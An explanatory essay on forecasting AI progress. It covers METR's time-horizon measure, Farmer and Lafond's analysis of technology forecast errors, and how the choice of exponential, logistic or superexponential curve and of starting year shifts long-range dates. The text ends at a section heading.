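# How near-term forecasts of AI progress feed long-term ones, and whether forecasts can anticipate sudden breaks

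## What near-term forecasts, long-term forecasts and breaks in a trend are

A forecast of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is a statement about what AI systems will be able to do by some date, usually with a probability attached. For example, a forecast might say when an AI system will be able to complete, on its own, a software project that would take a skilled programmer a year. No one can run that test today, but researchers can time people on much shorter tasks, record which of them AI systems complete, measure how the length of those tasks grows from one generation of systems to the next, and extrapolate. Any forecast that names a date has to start from a trend like this, even if the forecaster relies on impressions rather than measurements.

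METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, publishes one of the most widely cited measurements of AI progress, the *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured in a skilled human's working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and counted a month of work as 167 hours, which makes a year about 2,000 hours. Since May 2026, METR's current results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the present set of tasks. A one-year horizon is about 125 times as long as that, and the series has no reliable data in between.

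A *long-term forecast* is one whose outcome will stay unknown for many years, or one that concerns a milestone well beyond present systems. A date for the year-long project is long-term in the second sense, even if the project turns out to be only three years off, because it depends on a stretch of progress that no one has observed. A *near-term forecast* resolves soon enough for someone to score it and use the score to revise longer forecasts. For AI, that usually means within about two years. *Forecast distance* is the time between making a forecast and the date it concerns.

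In practice, near-term forecasts differ from long-term ones in that they can soon be scored. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that no forecaster has a track record on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people), since AGI has not arrived. They propose tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away instead. Everyone can check a forecast that an AI system will pass 90 percent on a named exam by a named year, but no one can yet check a forecast of when systems will reach human-level general intelligence, and people also disagree about what would count.

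### Trends, logarithmic scales and doubling times

A trend is a regular pattern in how a measured quantity has changed over time. Suppose AI systems could handle tasks of 1 hour in the first year, then 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours in the years after. On an ordinary graph, these points form a curve that gets steeper. On a *logarithmic scale*, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, they form a straight line, which is easy to extend. The *doubling time*, the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double, is one year in this example.

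The arithmetic of extension is short. A quantity that starts at N₀ and has a doubling time d will stand at N₀ × 2^(t/d) after a time t. To find the wait for some target N, count the doublings that remain, log₂(N/N₀), and multiply by d. From 16 hours to 2,000 hours there are almost exactly seven doublings. With a doubling time of one year the year-long project is seven years away, and with a doubling time of six months it is three and a half. (Both rates are invented for the example.)

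This result depends entirely on today's level, the size of the target and the assumption that the doubling time will hold for seven more doublings. Sarma and colleagues note that trend extrapolation assumes continuity, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

### Discontinuities, changes of slope and surprises

A *break* is any lasting departure from a trend. It comes in two forms, which are easiest to see against a series that doubles every year: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32.

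In a *discontinuity*, the level jumps in one step and then growth resumes at the old rate, as in the yearly values 1, 2, 4, 32, 64, 128. The level reaches 32 in the fourth year instead of the sixth, so the jump is worth two extra years of progress. Measuring jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate allows comparisons between technologies as different as ships and computer chips, and the research group AI Impacts bases its numerical definition of a discontinuity on this measure.

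In a *change of slope*, the rate of progress rises or falls permanently, without a separate jump in level. In the series 1, 2, 4, 16, 64, 256, the quantity doubles each year until the third year and quadruples each year after that. In 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, it doubles until the third year and then stops growing. Sarma and colleagues count such a plateau as a discontinuity, which is common usage, but a plateau involves no jump and would have different causes from a jump.

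A discontinuity and a change in slope can be impossible to tell apart at first. If a series runs 1, 2, 4, 16 in successive years, the last value is twice what the trend implied. If 32 and 64 follow, the series has had a discontinuity worth one year of progress. If 64 and 256 follow, the slope has changed, and two years after the break the value is already four times what it would have been after a discontinuity alone. Real series are also noisy and seldom bend at a single point. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, tests a method for detecting accelerations on the simple case of one breakpoint. The paper acknowledges that real accelerations might be more continuous and need other methods.

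A *surprise*, unlike a break, depends on what people believed. It is an outcome to which forecasters had given a low probability, whether or not the trend broke. The series 1, 2, 4, 8 contains no break, but its fourth value is a surprise if forecasters had given a value of 8 or more a one-in-twenty chance. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and experienced generalist forecasters predicted scores on tests such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The actual scores fell in the far upper tail of the forecasts. They were therefore a surprise, but this does not show whether they had departed from their earlier trend.

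Some cases are still hard to classify. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a measure related to METR's that covers only tasks a model answers without writing out its reasoning. *Think Fast*, an earlier work by the same researchers, used data up to April 2026 to forecast that this figure could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and might reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The researchers now estimate 15 to 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. The forecast was off by years. But the 7 minutes was a median, so the miss is a surprise in the strict sense only if the forecasters also gave the actual outcome a low probability. The model also came close to exhausting the test, so the researchers allow a range from 8 minutes to an hour, and the miss would be much smaller at 8 minutes. A single result from such a test cannot show whether the level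 jumped or the slope changed.

### A jump in the technology and a jump in the forecast

People use "discontinuous" to describe two kinds of jump in AI, either of which can happen without the other. One is a jump in the technology, as in the invented series above. The other is a jump in the forecast, when the date that experts or a crowd expect moves a long way in a short time.

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have jumped to earlier dates. According to Sarma and colleagues, a survey of AI researchers in 2022 gave a median date of 2060 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and a similar survey in 2023 gave 2047, 13 years earlier. On Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, the median date for AGI (by the platform's own, less demanding criteria) moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. These figures are opinions rather than measurements of AI systems,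 and opinions about distant dates shift easily. Sarma and colleagues also report that changing how a question is framed, while keeping the definition fixed, can shift survey estimates by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the difference between the two surveys.

Such revisions can happen even when a technology improves smoothly. Suppose a forecaster believes that seven doublings remain and that each takes twelve months. New data then persuade her that the doubling time has been eight months all along. Her expected date at once moves 28 months earlier (seven doublings times four months), although the technology is still on the same trend. People who notice the trend only when a striking product appears will revise even more abruptly.

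A discontinuity in the technology can also come as no surprise, though this case is less familiar. For example, a company might open a data centre with ten times the computing power of its old one, on a date it announced two years before. Its computing power would jump on opening day, but anyone who had read the announcement would not need to revise their forecast.

A measurement can jump too, even when the technology and people's expectations haven't changed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimates 14 models using a larger set of tasks and gives somewhat different values for each, mostly within the earlier margins of error. In March 2026, METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its results. A reader who compares figures from before and after such a revision may see a break caused by the change in measurement.

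People also confuse fast progress with discontinuous progress. Sarma and colleagues cite the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who in 2018 defined a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Such growth would be extremely rapid by historical standards, but it would still be continuous, and its early part would give warning of the rest.

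### What the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index measure

Two series serve as the main evidence on general AI progress, and they use different kinds of measure. The time horizon is measured in human working time. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with an automatic test of success. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded. Human timings are missing or unusable for 29 percent of the 228 tasks (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*), and METR uses expert estimates for these.

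METR then has each AI system attempt every task several times and fits a curve to the results. In the version that Kwa and colleagues set out, the probability that a system completes a task of length t is

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit supplies β, which governs how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen, and h. When t equals h the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The same curve yields an 80 percent horizon, which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter. Release dates play no part in the fit. Researchers plot the horizons against the dates afterwards, so any regular growth in the plot is an observation and not something the method builds in.

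The term "time horizon" misleads people in several ways. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the system works. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A system with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. According to METR, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Finally, METR counts only coherent work that people could not simply divide among themselves, so a thousand separate one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task.

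The human in the definition is a newcomer to the project, such as a freelance contractor, so "a year-long project" is an imprecise target unless it is clear who would take a year. On a small set of METR's own programming issues, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took five to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and that the AI systems' results matched the contractors' times better. If that ratio held for large projects, which is far from certain, a project that takes an experienced team member a year would be two to four doublings further away than one that takes a newcomer a year.

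The *Epoch Capabilities Index* has no such natural unit. It combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems), 41 in Epoch AI's description, into one number for general capability. Individual benchmarks stop being informative once the best systems score near 100 percent, so the index links easier tests to harder ones through the models that have taken both. A statistical fit estimates how difficult each benchmark is and gives higher values to models that do well on the difficult ones. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum, and values are meaningful only relative to one another. Because all the data are fitted together, adding a new model or benchmark can slightly change the values of old ones. Developers can also inflate their models' values by training towards particular tests.

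The index is meant to be linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as large an advance as a rise from 140 to 150. On METR's scale, multiplying the time horizon by the same factor counts as an equal advance. When Epoch AI launched the index, it observed that 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon.

Equal multiples of task length are probably not equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data for 26 AI systems, fitting a flexible curve to relate the time a task takes humans to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost steadily elsewhere, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a system's underlying ability improved at a constant pace, its time horizon would therefore still grow faster between 2 and 30 minutes because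 of the scale. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the overall exponential growth, but their result means that a break in one series is more credible when a series on a different scale also shows it.

Anyone who relies on a distant forecast date has to ask how much can be learned about much later milestones from forecasts that resolve within a couple of years. They also have to ask whether anyone can foresee a break before it appears in the data by studying earlier technologies, how abilities emerge in AI systems, or what drives and limits progress.

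## How forecast error grows with distance

Extending a trend gives a forecast date but doesn't show how wrong that date is likely to be. Estimating the error requires a model of how progress deviates from its trend, and many past forecasts to test the model against. AI is too young to have many, so the best evidence comes from older technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015) derived a formula for the error of a trend forecast in *How predictable is technological progress?* and tested it on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, polystyrene and Japanese beer.

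Over 150 years, the inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three with no long-term trend, while solar modules became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013. A sceptic could ask why either pattern should hold for another 20 years. To find out, Farmer and Lafond applied the same mechanical rule to forecast many technologies from past dates, then measured how far the forecasts missed.

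### Shocks that fade and shocks that stay

Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The generalised form of Moore's law holds that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year, though the percentage differs between technologies. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, the cost would then follow a straight line over time. Real costs scatter around that line, and the error in a long-range forecast depends on how they scatter.

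One possibility is a fixed trend line. If y(t) is the natural logarithm of cost in year t, then

y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t),

where μ, the *drift*, is the average yearly change in log cost (negative for a technology that gets cheaper) and e(t) is that year's random deviation. A bad year has no effect on the next one, because costs return to the line. Someone who knew the line exactly could forecast 20 years ahead as accurately as one year ahead.

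Farmer and Lafond use a *random walk with drift* instead:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t).

In the random walk, each year starts from where the last one ended, and n(t) is a random shock. Suppose a shock of 0.2 makes a product 22 percent more expensive than expected this year. On the fixed line, the product returns to its expected price next year, but in the random walk it stays 22 percent more expensive in every later year, apart from the effect of new shocks, so the shocks accumulate. Every shock is a small discontinuity, but because μ is constant, the model doesn't allow the slope to change.

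Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) ran earlier tests with fixed trend lines. On similar data, Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially at short distances. Most of the series are too short for the usual statistical tests to distinguish the two models, so the main evidence for the random walk is its forecasting accuracy.

### The error formula

The forecast is the latest log cost plus the estimated drift multiplied by the number of years ahead. The estimated drift is the average of the last m yearly changes. This equals the total change over those m years divided by m, so it depends only on the first and last values in the window.

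Future shocks can throw off a forecast made this way. If the yearly shocks are independent and each has variance K², their variances add up to τK² over τ years. Good and bad years partly cancel, so the typical error from these shocks grows only with the square root of the number of years ahead.

The forecaster may also have misjudged the slope. If each yearly change has a noise variance of K², a slope estimated by averaging m changes has an error variance of K²/m. The same error recurs every year, so the yearly errors add up instead of cancelling. After τ years the total error is τ times as large, and its variance is τ²K²/m.

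Adding the two gives K²(τ + τ²/m). One more allowance is necessary, because the forecaster has to estimate the yearly variance from the same m changes, and a handful of changes gives a poor estimate. Measured in units of that estimated variance, the mean squared error is

(m−1)/(m−3) × (τ + τ²/m).

With m = 5, the factor in front is 2. The result is 2 × (1 + 0.2) = 2.4 one year ahead and 2 × (10 + 20) = 60 ten years ahead. The misjudged slope accounts for a sixth of the total at one year and two thirds at ten. The two sources of error are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the data extend back.

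The log cost of transistors fell by 0.50 a year, or about 39 percent, with yearly noise of 0.24. For a ten-year forecast based on only five past changes, the typical error is 0.24 times the square root of 60, or about 1.86, which corresponds to a factor of about 6. The expected fall over those ten years is about 150-fold, so a forecaster should regard a fall of 23-fold or 950-fold as an ordinary outcome. An error of 1.86 equals a little under four years of progress at the average rate.

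The 0.24 in this calculation comes from the transistor's whole 38-year record, but the factor of 2 allows for noise estimated from only five changes. Treating 0.24 as known removes that factor and reduces the typical error from about 6-fold to 3.7-fold. But real forecasts were less accurate than this simple model predicts, and correcting for that brings the typical error back up to about 5.5-fold.

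### What 6,391 past forecasts showed

A *hindcast* tests a forecasting method by using it to forecast a past period from only the data available before that period. For each technology, Farmer and Lafond started from every year that had five earlier changes on record, estimated the drift and the noise from those five, and forecast every later year in the series. This produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. They divided each error by the noise estimated for that technology, so that errors for milk and memory chips were on a common scale and could be pooled.

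The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the mean squared error at each distance was roughly double the predicted value. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to *autocorrelation*, the tendency of an unusually good year to be followed by another. In their extended model, a shock v adds v to the level in one year and θv in the next, for a total of (1 + θ)v, and shocks cancel less readily. A value of θ = 0.63 matched the observed errors across all 20 distances, and at long range it raises the mean squared error by a factor of about 1.9.

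That value is less certain than the formula. Farmer and Lafond chose it to fit the errors. Averaging the values estimated directly from each technology gives only about 0.25, which their tests reject as too low. They suspect that θ differs between technologies, but the series are too short to estimate it for each one. Some of the autocorrelation may also come from recording prices as yearly averages, which are autocorrelated even when the underlying series is a pure random walk. The correction mainly affects the width of the error bars. Using it to improve the central forecast reduced errors by only a few percent.

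At longer distances, the forecasts also tended to predict slightly faster progress than occurred. Up to 11 years ahead, the difference could easily be due to chance. Beyond that, there is evidence of a real bias, though it comes from fewer technologies.

Technologies that improved faster were also noisier. Across the 53 technologies, yearly noise was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, a relationship that accounts for 87 percent of the variation in noise. Farmer and Lafond knew of no prior reason to expect this relationship. They suggest that investors may be trading risk against return, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations. The table applies the five-change formula to some of their estimates.

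| Technology | Yearly change in log cost | Yearly noise | Expected ten-year fall | Typical ten-year error | Error in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | 4,400-fold | 620-fold | 8 |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 150-fold | 6-fold | 4 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | −0.45 | 0.38 | 90-fold | 19-fold | 7 |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 2.7-fold | 3.2-fold | 12 |
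| Acrylic fibre | −0.10 | 0.06 | 2.7-fold | 1.6-fold | 5 |

The error in forecasting the level of DNA sequencing is about a hundred times that for transistors, but measured in years of progress it is only twice as large. Noise rises roughly in proportion to the speed of improvement, so a fast technology's level can be very hard to forecast even if the timing of its progress is not much harder to forecast than a slower technology's. Transistors improved unusually smoothly for their speed, so they make forecasting look easier than it usually is. For solar modules, which fell in cost at the same rate as acrylic fibre, five past price changes would not have been enough to be confident that the modules would be any cheaper in ten years.

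### Extreme shocks and breaks

Farmer and Lafond found little evidence that the forecast errors were *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values were much more common than under the normal bell curve. Heavy tails would be expected if a few enormous shocks had caused most of the error. When Farmer and Lafond simulated random walks with heavy-tailed shocks, the extra error appeared mostly at short distances, whereas in the real data it persisted at long distances. However, 53 series are a small sample for detecting very rare events, and AI Impacts has searched for historical jumps directly.

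These records contain breaks, which Farmer and Lafond neither modelled nor removed. A break after the forecast date produces a large error in the hindcast, so the pooled errors already include breaks at the rate at which these technologies had them. A break inside the data window raises the estimated noise and widens the error bars. Solar module prices, for example, strayed far from their trend in the early 2000s. A forecast made from 2013, using all 33 available changes, projected that prices would fall about 10 percent a year. Partly because of that earlier deviation, it still gave a probability of about 5 percent that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

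Error bars of this kind allow for typical breaks but can't be used to predict a particular one. If large, lasting changes of slope had been common, errors could have grown faster with distance than the formula allows. Farmer and Lafond saw no strong sign of that within 20 years, and they conclude that breaks are not frequent or large enough to defeat forecasting. Their conclusion applies to the average technology in their sample, so it is little help in forecasting a technology whose circumstances are unlike any in the sample.

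### How much of the past to use

The forecaster chooses the length of the data window. Farmer and Lafond used five changes for most of their tests because a short window leaves more years to forecast, but they did not claim that five was best. For a forecast ten years ahead, lengthening the window from five changes to 16 cuts the mean squared error given by the formula from 60 to about 19. The error would still be 10 if the slope and noise were known exactly, because future shocks alone contribute that much and more past data cannot reduce their contribution.

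A long window gives a more reliable estimate of the slope if the slope has not changed. Suppose a technology's log cost fell by 0.3 a year for twelve years and then by 0.6 a year for four, and that the faster rate will continue. These numbers are invented, and the noise is assumed to be known and equal to the transistor's, 0.24. A window of all 16 yearly changes averages the two periods and gives an estimated fall of 0.375 a year. Its forecast for ten years ahead is typically wrong by a factor of about 12. A window of the last four changes contains only the new rate, and its forecast is typically wrong by a factor of about 4. If the slope had never changed, the typical error would have been a factor of 2.6 for the long window and still about 4 for the short one.

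A trend estimated from a short window of past data adapts quickly to real changes, but it often reflects chance variation rather than a new trend. In the data, errors fell steadily as the window grew from four changes to 16, by about as much as one would expect if slopes were constant. The pattern continued up to 35 changes, though only five technologies had records that long. METR's doubling times raise the same problem, since a fit to recent models alone gives a different rate from a fit to the whole series.

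### Forecasting from production instead of time

A forecaster might do better by tying progress to something that drives it. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues tested this in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). They used *experience curves*, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. This pattern is also known as Wright's law, after a 1936 study of aircraft manufacture. They estimate that the cost of solar modules falls by 23 percent per doubling.

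They recast the law as a random walk in which the yearly change in log cost equals a constant times the yearly growth in log cumulative production, plus a shock. The error again has one part for accumulated shocks and one for a misjudged slope, but the slope part now depends on how much production grows over the forecast period, not on the number of years. If cumulative production grows at the same steady rate before and after the forecast date, the formula reduces to τ + τ²/m. If it grows twice as fast afterwards, the slope part becomes four times as large, because the forecaster extrapolates twice as far beyond past experience in the same number of years.

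In hindcasts on 51 of the same technologies, experience curves were only slightly more accurate than forecasts based on time alone, even though Lafond and colleagues supplied the true future production figures, which no real forecaster would have. Most of the gain came at the longest distances, where there were few forecasts. The two methods perform similarly because cumulative production grows at a nearly constant rate. When production grows by about 10 percent a year, adding it up over time removes roughly 95 percent of the variance in its yearly growth. Nagy and colleagues had also found that Wright's law, the experience curve, was only slightly more accurate than Moore's law, the time trend.

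Forecasts from the calendar trend and from Wright's law should diverge once production stops growing exponentially. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) calculate that solar and wind power would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036 if they kept spreading at present rates, so deployment has to slow before then. The calendar trend puts solar electricity at about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, while Wright's law, combined with plausible slower deployment, puts it at $12 to $15. They still regard the choice of method as an open question after tests on about 60 technologies.

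Baumgärtner and Farmer's analysis of wind power shows a weakness in any single trend line. Turbine costs have fallen by about 4 percent a year, while the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen at all. As turbines get cheaper, those other costs make up more of the total, so they expect wind electricity to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. A straight line through the logarithm of total cost would eventually pass below that floor. The error formula allows for noise around a constant slope, but not for a slope that must flatten because one component has stopped improving.

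### Economic forecasts up to 50 years ahead

Few technologies have records long enough to test forecasts much beyond 20 years, but economic statistics go back further. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, used 136 annual series, most running from the 1870s to 2020. The series cover ten variables, such as output per person, inflation and interest rates, in up to 18 countries. Lunsford and West used six statistical models to forecast the average of each series over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. Each forecast included a range meant to contain the outcome 68 percent of the time, and they counted how often it did.

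One of these models treats each year's growth as an independent draw around a constant average, which is the same as a random walk with drift in the logarithm of the level. For series that tend to return to an average, such as growth rates, its ranges were too narrow, and increasingly so at longer distances. They contained the outcome in a median of 50 percent of cases at 10 years, 42 percent at 25 years and 27 percent at 50 years.

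Much of the trouble came from variables that strongly resemble their values from the year before. The simple model did about as well as the better ones at ten years for growth in output per person and in productivity, where this resemblance is weak. A model that lets each year depend on the one before had median coverage of 70, 66 and 54 percent at the three distances, across all the series that return to an average. Its ten-year ranges were typically about 1.4 times as wide as the simple model's. Farmer and Lafond's correction for autocorrelation widens long-range errors by nearly the same factor, although the data and models are quite different.

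Interest rates and other series that wander without returning to an average need a different model. For these, a random walk had median coverage (the share of outcomes that fell within the forecast range) of 70 percent at ten years and 78 percent at 50, though at 50 years the middle half of the results ran from 44 to 89 percent. Lunsford and West judge that some models are reasonably well calibrated (their coverage is close to what was intended) up to 25 years, but none at 50. Even 150 years of data barely test a 50-year forecast, because fitting the first model uses 48 years, which leaves room in a typical series for at most two 50-year forecasts that do not overlap.

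### Limits of the technology data

Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because the costs of those 13 had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over the full record. One was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster partway through the record could not have applied this filter, because it depends on later data, and would sometimes have picked nuclear power as a promising technology. The hindcasts therefore probably understate the errors that such a forecaster would have made.

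The sample is also lopsided. Farmer and Lafond took whatever data they could find, and 39 of the 53 series are classed as chemicals, many of them from a single book published in 1972. Lafond and colleagues warn that series from the literature on experience curves are likely to have strong sample bias. But repeating the analysis on random halves of the data did not change how errors grew with distance.

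Nearly all the figures are costs or prices per unit, which do not fully reflect changes in quality. Television sets, for example, improved greatly in ways that do not show in their price. Farmer and Lafond argue that cleaner data would make technologies look more predictable, since bad measurement adds noise. But there is no reason to assume that the same levels of noise and autocorrelation apply to measures of what a technology can do, such as METR's time horizon. The formula would apply to such a measure if its logarithm followed a random walk with a steady drift, which is hard to establish from a few years of data.

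## How the choice of curve and of starting year changes the distant forecast

The error formula for technology costs assumes a constant underlying rate of progress, which the forecaster estimates from a chosen window of past data. AI forecasters disagree about both the window and the shape of the curve. As a result, forecasts based on the same few METR time-horizon measurements can differ by years on when AI will be able to complete a one-month or one-year task, because curves that nearly coincide over the observed period separate quickly after it.

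### METR's 2025 trend line

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of time horizon against release date for 12 frontier models (the most capable of their time) from 2019 to 2025. The horizons ranged from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The slope of a straight line fitted by least squares corresponds to a doubling time of 207 days. To estimate the margin of error, they repeated the calculation 10,000 times on resampled tasks and runs, and 95 percent of the results fell between 166 and 240 days.

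The margins of error for individual models are much wider, but most of the error is common to all of them. If the eight-hour tasks in the collection happen to be easy for AI systems, every model's horizon comes out too high. That raises the whole line but barely changes its slope, so Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon.

The slope also matters more for a distant forecast. One of their examples starts from an older model, o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. A one-month horizon (167 working hours) is then eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. If o1's true horizon were half as long, one more doubling would be needed, adding 0.6 years. Twice the doubling time would add 4.8 years. Requiring more reliability has an effect similar to lowering the starting horizon. Horizons at 80 percent success are four to six times shorter than at 50 percent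 but double every 204 days, so requiring 80 percent delays each milestone by roughly 13 to 17 months.

Kwa and colleagues extended the 2019–2025 trend line and put the one-month horizon in mid-2029, with an 80 percent interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030, though the paper's introduction gives mid-2031 as the later end. When they used only the models of 2024 and 2025, the date moved to 2027 or even late 2026. They had little confidence in that faster trend, which was based on seven models.

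The two-year interval is narrow because it covers only the choice of tasks, models and statistical settings. It leaves out a future change in the trend and the possibility that METR's tasks are a poor guide to real work, and Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty to those two things.

In the months after the paper, horizons grew faster than the long-run line predicted. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) observed that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper. A doubling time of 207 days implies growth of only 2.5 times over that period. Sixfold growth corresponds to a doubling about every three and a half months, much closer to the 2024–2025 trend.

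### Three starting years, three forecasts

The same month, METR released *Time Horizon 1.1*, an enlarged set of tasks, with doubling times for three starting years. The table also shows how long it would take at each rate to reach a horizon of one month or one year (2,000 hours), starting from 320 minutes, the horizon METR then gave for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One month is about five doublings away and one year about eight and a half.

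| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Wait for one month | Wait for one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 2.7 years | 4.6 years |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 1.8 years | 3.1 years |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |

The waits use the version 1.1 rates. They are simplified, because a fitted line would not pass exactly through the latest model, but the spread between them is realistic. For the one-year project, the choice of starting year alone changes the wait by two and a half years.

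The same three rates are hard to tell apart over a short period. Ten weeks after Claude Opus 4.5, they give horizons of about 7, 8 and 9.5 hours. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 itself ran from just under 3 hours to just over 12, so all three predictions fall within the uncertainty about the starting point.

Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, about ten weeks later, but its result did not show which rate was right. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) gives it a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, above all three predictions. Leaving out the roughly 15 percent of tasks that are publicly available lowers this to 7 hours 11 minutes, close to what the slowest rate predicts. The comparison is loose because METR had corrected a statistical mistake in the meantime, and the starting value of 320 minutes predates the correction.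 Still, choosing between two defensible sets of tasks made more difference than choosing between doubling times of 89 and 196 days.

### Exponential, superexponential and logistic curves

All of these forecasts use the exponential curve, which for a starting horizon h₀ and a doubling time d is

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d).

In *superexponential growth*, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes d and every later one takes 10 percent less time than its predecessor. The time needed for n doublings is then

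d × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 10d × (1 − 0.9^n).

However many doublings there are, 0.9^n stays above zero and the total stays below 10d. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into ten times the length of the first. Solving for n and putting the result into 2^n gives the curve

h(t) = h₀ × (1 − t/(10d))^(−6.58),

where 6.58 is ln 2 divided by −ln 0.9. As t approaches 10d the bracket approaches zero and the horizon grows without limit.

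Unlike most quantities, such as the number of transistors on a chip, a time horizon can meaningfully be infinite. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI system would have an infinite 50 percent time horizon if it could do every task that human experts can, however long, with at least 50 percent success. If anyone builds such a system, the time horizon must have grown faster than exponentially at some point. Forecasters cannot infer from this when the acceleration would begin, or whether it would be visible years ahead. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives such superexponential growth a large role in its models.

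A *logistic curve* has a ceiling K:

h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))).

Long before t₀, the logistic curve is almost identical to an exponential with a doubling time of ln 2/k. At t₀, the inflection, it reaches half its ceiling, and from then on it adds fewer minutes each month. Its proportional growth rate is k × (1 − h/K), where h is the current time horizon and K is the ceiling. At one tenth of the ceiling, growth has therefore slowed by only 10 percent, which lengthens the doubling time by 11 percent. METR's range for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, much too wide to reveal such a slowdown.

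In the next table, all three curves start at 320 minutes with an initial doubling time of about 131 days. The logistic curve's ceiling is ten times its starting value, and each superexponential doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. These settings are invented.

| Time after the start | Logistic | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131 days | 10 hours | 11 hours | 11 hours |
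| 262 days | 18 hours | 21 hours | 23 hours |
| 2 years | 48 hours | 255 hours | 1,150 hours |
| 3 years | 53 hours | 1,770 hours | about 800,000 hours |

After almost nine months, the highest forecast is about 1.3 times the lowest. METR's margins of error for a single recent model are often a factor of two in each direction, so no measurement at that point could show which curve is right. After two years, the highest forecast is 24 times the lowest. After three years, the exponential curve has nearly reached one-year projects, the logistic curve will never reach even one-month tasks, and the superexponential curve has passed any task length with a clear meaning.

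Kwa and colleagues chose the exponential because it fitted very well with only two parameters, accounting for at least 96 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. A straight line in raw minutes and a hyperbola both fitted badly. In a simple hyperbola, A/(T − t), each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the bad fit is evidence against acceleration that drastic but only weak evidence against each doubling being 10 percent shorter than the last. They also considered a milder superexponential curve, the double exponential. It becomes an ordinary exponential when one of its parameters is small, so it can never fit worse, but with 12 models they thought the extra parameters were more likely to fit noise than to improve the forecast.

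A later essay, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, similarly finds that superexponential growth is not yet well supported on METR's own measure. It finds better support on an alternative measure that requires AI systems to match human reliability instead of a fixed 50 percent success rate. The evidence for acceleration therefore depends partly on which measure of progress the forecaster uses.

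The ceiling of a logistic curve has almost no effect on its early part, so early data contain almost no information about where the ceiling is. METR warns that small changes in those data can produce "wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings), and gives this as a reason not to fit a logistic curve before growth visibly slows.

### A logistic fit that put the turning point in June 2025

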